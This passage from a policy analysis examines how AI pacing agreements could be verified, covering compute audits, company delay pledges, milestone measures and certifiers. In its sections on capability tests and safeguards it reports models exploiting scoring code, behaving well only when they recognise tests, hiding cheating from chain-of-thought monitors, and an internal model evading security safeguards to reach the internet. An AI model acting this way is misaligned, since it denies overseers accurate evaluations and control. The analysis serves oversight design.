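The error stays that small only if the log covers nearly all the compute a company uses. Suppose a company logs 100 units of compute and reports that 20 percent went to capability research, but it also rents 10 units that it doesn't log and uses them all for capabilities. The true share is then 27 percent (30 units out of 110), so this omission alone takes the error above 6 points. Auditors could compare the log with purchase records, cloud bills and, eventually, readings from the chip-level monitors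 that governments might also use.

The auditors also have to notice when a company labels capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen worry most about this and about outside compute, partly because neither requires an outright lie. Once a company has to keep one number low, its staff have a reason to label borderline projects in whatever way keeps it low. A company could also report busy chips as idle, or use the answers it sells to customers as training data. Some employees might deceive their own managers.

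Drawing the line between categories takes judgement, and Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such ambiguities create loopholes in laws that depend on compute thresholds. They want accounting standards that leave less room for gaming but don't penalise companies for reducing risks. The second aim is hard to reconcile with counting all dual-purpose work as capabilities, because a company near its limit would then have a reason to drop safety research that also makes its models more useful.

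The error also limits how small the steps of a staged agreement can be. If each report can be off by six percentage points of total compute in either direction, a company that changed nothing could seem to have cut its share by 12 points between one report and the next. Outsiders could therefore check each step of a cut from 66 to 20 percent if it were made in three steps of about 15 points, but not if it were made in ten steps of 4 or 5 points.

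A limit on the share also becomes less restrictive as a company's total compute grows, and even a perfect audit wouldn't fix this. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for whole countries, 20 percent of it will equal the original 66 percent after about ten months. The company could then do as much capability research as before, having complied throughout. A durable agreement would need to limit chip-hours as well as the share.

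The AI Futures Project has suggested a blunter alternative, a temporary pause during which companies might have to spend all their compute on running finished models. This would be easier to check because auditors wouldn't have to judge the purpose of each research project. But it would also stop safety research that involves training models. If the rules made an exception for that research, auditors would again have to judge what projects were for.

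### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

One of the two promises about timing that Anthropic made on 30 November was to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule exempts safety work. According to Business Standard, Amodei described it as an experimental first measure to slow recursive self-improvement.

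Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that the delay would give the company time to improve the security of its model weights and "the quality of its alignment". He said no particular incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to areas such as alignment.

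An evaluator with access to the job logs could probably confirm that pretraining had not begun, because a run that large is hard to overlook. Staff lists and interviews would show whether 100 people had moved. It is harder to confirm that the delay was a sacrifice. Schedules often slip for ordinary reasons such as late chips, so the evaluator would need planning documents from before the announcement showing that the company was ready to start in November. Even then, the company can keep improving its algorithms and data during the delay, so it may lose less than six weeks of progress.

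Good logs would make the 14-day rule easier to check. Dean and Larsen propose a format in which entries for internal work include the model's name and a reference to any AI research jobs it launched. An auditor could pull out everything the new model did in its first 14 days and look for capability research. The audit could take place months later, so the short wait wouldn't be a problem.

But someone has to decide when the time period starts, because training produces a series of intermediate versions, and one saved a week before the end may be nearly as useful as the finished model. The rule also depends on which models count as advancing the frontier and what counts as safety work. If Anthropic makes these decisions itself, an outsider can confirm only that it followed its own interpretation of the rule. Adopting Dean and Larsen's definition, which counts mixed safety and capabilities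 research as capabilities research, would make the exemption narrower and harder to abuse.

The wait will slow Anthropic very little. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old one did, two weeks without it would lose Anthropic only 2.8 days of progress, because its researchers would carry on with the old model. The statutory wait that Amodei wants would be at least four times as long. For now, the rule is more valuable as a rehearsal than as a delay. An evaluator could find out whether anyone can check such a wait before a rival or a regulator has to rely on it.

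In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively. OpenAI was responding to a failure in its own systems, whereas Anthropic chose its delay without such a failure.

A complete stop would be simpler to verify than Anthropic's rule, because any training would violate it. Because Anthropic's rule uses the word "most", an auditor would need a list of the models that the pause covered and proof that work on them had not continued under another name. METR's planned assessment couldn't provide this, since records of one training run can't show that all the others stopped.

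Neither company made its restraint depend on a rival's. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other developers to delay their models too, but Anthropic did not say that it would start sooner if they refused. These actions are closer to the opening concession in GRIT, and a rival could respond with a delay of its own.

### The White House accord

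The closest the companies have come to a joint commitment is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the four-point accord focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". It leaves the companies to regulate themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord.

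On 3 December the government and the companies set dates for some of the work, which CNA listed from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls on models that access other systems in unexpected ways |
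| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These milestones depend only on the date, so Google must have an auditor on 1 January even if Meta has none. Meeting them also doesn't commit a company to a harder step in February. The accord would become a conditional commitment only if the companies agreed, for instance, to disclose their compute once all six had auditors in place.

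Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but they will learn much less about how good the auditor is. A company can meet the December date by hiring a firm with a narrow brief and no right to publish. The dates could still help prepare for a pacing agreement, which would need auditors with some experience of these companies, because that experience takes time to gain.

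### How two companies might do it

Suppose companies A and B each spend 66 percent of their compute on capability research. They agree to reduce this to 51 percent, then 36, then 20, with matching limits on chip-hours. Assume that a government has dealt with the antitrust problem. The companies jointly choose one auditor and give it the same access to both companies.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
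| 1–14 | Both companies keep capability research under 51 percent |
| 21 | Both send their figures to the auditor, which publishes them at the same time |
| 35 | The auditor reports whether both companies passed |
| 42 | If both passed, the limit falls to 36 percent |

Publishing the figures together stops either company from adjusting its own after seeing the other's.

The auditor's figures can be wrong by 6 points either way, so a company passes only if its audited share is 45 percent or less, and is clearly in breach only if the share is above 57 percent. If the auditor puts A's share at 43 percent and B's at 44, both pass and the next reduction begins on day 42. Because of this margin of error, honest companies would have to aim somewhat below the limit.

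Suppose B's report is late. The limit stays at 51 percent for both companies, so A doesn't have to cut further without B's report. If B still hasn't reported after 28 days, the agreement treats this as a breach, and A can go back to 66 percent. A could probably tolerate B going back to 66 percent during those 28 days, because the extra capability research B could do would only equal what the 51 percent limit allows in about eight days.

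The same delay is much more dangerous at the last stage. If the limit is 20 percent and B secretly uses 66, it gains the equivalent of 64 extra days over 28 days. To keep that gain to eight days, A would have to be free to respond in less than four days. The deadlines should therefore get shorter as the limits get tighter. By the final stage, fortnightly reports would be too slow, and the auditor would need to watch the logs continuously.

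A dispute needs a different response, because B may be honest. Suppose the auditor puts B at 50 percent, but B says a project using 7 percent of its compute was safety research. The limit stays the same while a second auditor examines only that project and reports within 14 days. If the second auditor agrees with B, B's share is 43 percent and the next reduction goes ahead two weeks late. If not, B has not passed the audit but has not clearly broken the agreement either, and it gets another reporting period to bring the figure down to 45 percent.

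B could exploit this by staying at 50 percent indefinitely, which would avoid both a clear breach and the next cut. A would need the right to leave after, say, three inconclusive reports in a row. That right would sometimes end an agreement between honest companies with messy records, so it would be sensible for them to run the whole procedure a few times at 66 percent, before either had cut anything.

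An auditor would be hard to find at present. METR is an obvious candidate for an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI because it works with both, though David Sacks would object to its ties to Anthropic. METR has something close to an employee's access at Anthropic, but permission to study only a single training run at OpenAI. Until OpenAI gave it much more access, METR could report that Anthropic had passed but would have no basis for a finding on OpenAI, so the next reduction would not begin.

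## Whether AI milestones can be measured well enough

Even an auditor with full access to both companies can report only a number, and the companies have to agree on what it means. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less certain in the private version, where it called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. If OpenAI had promised to slow down once AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, the two companies could now be arguing over whether that had happened.

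A good milestone has to meet four criteria. Reaching it should mean that the risk has changed. Other parties should be able to measure it without taking the developer's word. It should be hard to manipulate for a party that wants a particular result. It should also be reached early enough before the danger that people have time to act.

Companies can manipulate AI test scores in either direction. They usually want high scores, but a company has a reason to score badly if a high score would trigger a limit.

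### Training compute

Compute gives the best warning because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. Inspectors could also check the total by the methods already described. Lawmakers have used compute thresholds for these reasons. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26.

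A compute limit becomes less strict over time because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and training efficiency triples each year. In two years, the same model will take 10^26/3², or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A limit still set at 10^26 FLOP would then allow a model that would take 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train today.

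Estimates of the real rate vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The tenfold figure from Fist and colleagues, used earlier, is above that range.

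| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed in two years | H100 chip-months | What a fixed 10^26 limit would allow, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | 31,000 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^27 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 1,000 | 10^28 |

At $2 per chip-hour, training the dangerous model in two years would cost about $45 million in the first row and $1.4 million in the last. The higher cost would limit how many groups could try, but the lower one hardly would.

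There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains it could explain came from a change in model design that helps large training runs much more than small ones. If so, small secret runs have improved less than the average suggests, and one formula may not suit both large and small runs.

Another reason not to rely on compute alone is that a trigger based only on compute would have missed a speed-up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

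### Capability tests

A model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous even if it took little compute to train. Capability tests therefore track the risk more closely than compute does. Outsiders can run these tests if the developer gives them the model, but they still have to decide what counts as a success.

METR's time horizon, a widely used example, is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Models sometimes cheat on such tasks by exploiting the software that scores them. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 model did this in 0.7 percent of attempts on one set of tasks and 30 percent on another, where it could see the scoring code.

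Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at four-hour tasks, completes 45 honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 40. Its success rate is 45 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if it counts as success, and 53 percent if evaluators discard those attempts. The model's time horizon is therefore below four hours under the first rule and above it under the other two. An agreement that used a four-hour horizon as a trigger would have to specify the rule beforehand. Counting cheating as failure measures honest work better, but it could understate the model's abilities, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly.

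Models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. That model is now old. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

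A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when a good result unlocks the next stage. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2 percent of real tasks but recognises nine in ten tests as tests and behaves well in those. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in only 0.2 percent of tests, so the model would pass a rule that required less than 0.5 percent. Running more tests wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 0.2 percent more precisely.

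Tests also give less warning than compute, since a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. The trigger should therefore be below the dangerous level. If an ability doubles every six months and safeguards take a year to build, the trigger has to be at a quarter of the dangerous level. If faster research cuts the doubling time to three months, the trigger has to be at a sixteenth.

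### The pace of AI-led research

The natural milestone for people who fear recursive self-improvement is how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's study of Anthropic is the best attempt so far to measure this from outside a company. It took 11 weeks and drew on internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and interviews with about 15 employees.

| Measure of the speed-up at Anthropic | Estimate |
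|---|---|
| Staff polls about their own productivity | 12 |
| Benchmark analysis that gives the highest figure | 2.9 |
| Anthropic's capability index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier company figure without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Benchmark analysis that gives the lowest figure | 1.1 |

*The figures come from Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?**

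An agreement triggered by a doubling would have taken effect under some of these measures but not others. Anthropic's older figure was lower mainly because it left out the newest models, so a rival that saw only released products would have underestimated the pace.

METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. For example, if AI makes half of a company's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the company becomes only 1.8 times as fast. The self-reported figures had also doubled in a few months, so a milestone based on them could be met because staff were enthusiastic about a new model.

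The estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If normal progress was 20 percent faster than that baseline, the estimated speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.6. METR also very tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, so a trigger that counted only AI's contribution would use a different figure.

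Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a rival that had to slow down because of METR's conclusion would want someone it trusted to see the evidence.

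People who have read the same report disagree about whether it shows that a threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of whether it had. A phrase like "dramatic acceleration" may be good enough for a company judging itself, but would be a poor basis for another company's obligations.

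### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) combines the shared capability thresholds described earlier with "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could change as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

OpenAI thinks perplexity, used alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for these thresholds. Pachocki had argued for it eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next, so lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

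OpenAI's main evaluation set is a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on it, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came once scores fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

Pachocki (2026) argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, saying that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, whether people or AI systems found the improvement. Perplexity can also give early warning. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final score on its internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. An agreement could therefore require a forecast of the score before a large run begins, though this wouldn't show what the model will be able to do.

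Pachocki listed four reservations, which Mint's *Explained* sets out:

1. Developers use different training data and evaluation sets, so their scores are hard to compare.
2. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
3. It misses advances made after pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.
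4. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the score has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is.

The third is the most damaging. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models. He still considers perplexity useful to publish, and Cotra called it a natural measure to base limits on.

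It is hard to say how large an improvement is when the floor, the lowest achievable error, is unknown. A drop from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a tenth if it is 0.2.

Measuring error per character instead of per token would fix part of the comparison problem. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same 1,000 characters, and each has a total error of 200. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their errors per token are 0.80 and 1.00, but both have an error per character of 0.2. This wouldn't remove the effect of different training data, though, and a company that wanted to stay within a limit could leave code out of pretraining and add it later.

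Perplexity also reveals little about how intelligent a model is "relative to people". Shlegeris and colleagues, in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), found that even a small version of GPT-3 predicted text better than people did. Perplexity can rank models, but comparing them with people requires another measure. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date for one, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

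### Evidence that safeguards work

OpenAI wants to make permission to pass the first threshold depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can see what a model is doing and why. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. Monitorability tracks the risk more closely than any measure of capability does, because a very capable model is less dangerous if its developer can reliably catch it misbehaving.

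An evaluator could test a monitor by planting examples of harmful behaviour and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches all of 300 independent examples, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of similar cases. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 examples. But harmful behaviour that a model conceals may be quite different from the planted examples.

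Developers can also make test results misleading by training models to pass the tests. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought. The model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. An evaluator would therefore need to know how the developer had trained the model, as well as how it performed on the test.

| Measure | Tracks the risk | Others can measure it | Resists manipulation | Gives warning |
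|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less so each year | Yes, at known sites | Fairly well | Yes, before training |
| Capability tests | Well, for the abilities tested | Yes, with access to the model | Poorly if models recognise tests | Only if the trigger is set low |
| Pace of AI-led research | Well, for recursive self-improvement | Only with deep access | Poorly for surveys, better for benchmarks | Some, but assessments are slow |
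| Perplexity | Partly, since it misses later training | Not yet across companies | Uncertain | Yes, for the score but not the abilities |
| Evidence that safeguards work | Most directly | Yes, with access to the model and its training | Poorly if developers train for the test | Yes, if required before the next stage |

No single measure passes all four tests, so an agreement should combine several. Compute could determine which planned runs need a review, capability tests could determine which safeguards apply, and evidence about those safeguards could determine whether the developer may continue. A model that passed its capability tests would still be subject to the compute limit, which would give some protection if the model had hidden its abilities.

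### Who certifies a milestone

The developer knows most about its models and can report fastest, but it has the most to gain from the result. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The understatement may not have been deliberate, since the evidence was ambiguous, but a rival can't tell whether it was.

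Outside evaluators, paid or unpaid, are more independent, despite the conflicts of interest already described. They can also compare rivals if several companies give them access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such access is encouraging for an agreement among companies, but METR has acknowledged that the methods in one of its earlier reviews would not have withstood a developer trying to game them.

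A government institute could have legal power to demand evidence, and could handle secrets that a company wouldn't show a nonprofit. It would suit a domestic law well. It would be less suitable for an agreement between states, because neither China nor the United States would trust the other's agency enough to relax a limit based on its findings.

States would therefore need a joint body. The IAEA did this job in the Iran deal, but a closer model may be the agency that Brazil and Argentina set up in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material. Its inspectors from each country visit sites in the other. An AI version would let each side see the evidence for itself, but it would also expose more secrets and risk deadlock.

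Requiring two certifiers to agree makes approval of an unsafe model less likely. Suppose each certifier wrongly approves an unsafe model 10 percent of the time and wrongly rejects a safe one equally often. If their errors are independent, both will approve an unsafe model only 1 percent of the time, but at least one will reject a safe model 19 percent of the time. The extra rejections are worth accepting when approval would unlock a large and irreversible step. For a small step, one certifier is probably enough.

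### Revising limits and settling disputes

The parties should decide in advance when to revise a limit, before anyone knows whom a change would help, because a company about to cross a threshold will find reasons to move it. To keep efficiency gains from weakening a compute limit by more than a factor of two between revisions, the parties need to revise it about every 14 months at the slowest rate in the earlier table, every eight months if efficiency triples each year, and every three and a half months at the fastest rate.

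The parties also need a default in case they can't agree. For example, the limit could fall threefold each year unless they agreed on another figure. If efficiency actually rose tenfold each year, the limit would be 11 times too loose after two years, compared with 100 times if it had stayed fixed. If efficiency rose only 1.8-fold each year, the limit would be nearly three times too strict after two years, which the parties could correct at the next revision.

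The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that governments can accept revisions of this kind. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. The parties can then tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all of them without new ratification. If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change. An AI agreement would have to move much faster, and the United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries outvote them. They might accept an automatic default more easily.

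Capability tests need revision too, because models eventually solve nearly every task in a test. Running the old and new tests side by side for a few months would show which score on the new one matches the old threshold. Evaluators should keep some tasks secret so that developers can't train for them.

Scheduled revision won't prevent disputes over a particular result, so the agreement should say how to treat uncertainty, such as METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9. If extra safeguards are due at 2, they are due now under a rule that uses the top of the interval, but not under one that uses the central estimate. If the interval is treated loosely as a probability distribution, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. If missing a real doubling would be ten times as bad as adding safeguards too early, the parties should act whenever that chance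 is above one in eleven, as it is here.

As in the two-company example, the current limit should stay in force during a dispute. Otherwise a company that wanted to leave could escape the limit by contesting a measurement. But a company that is behind might raise disputes to hold back a rival that is ready to move on, so each party should have only a few challenges. If a second certifier can't settle the dispute in the time allowed, the current limit should stay in force until the next scheduled revision, when the parties can replace the measure or use their right to leave.
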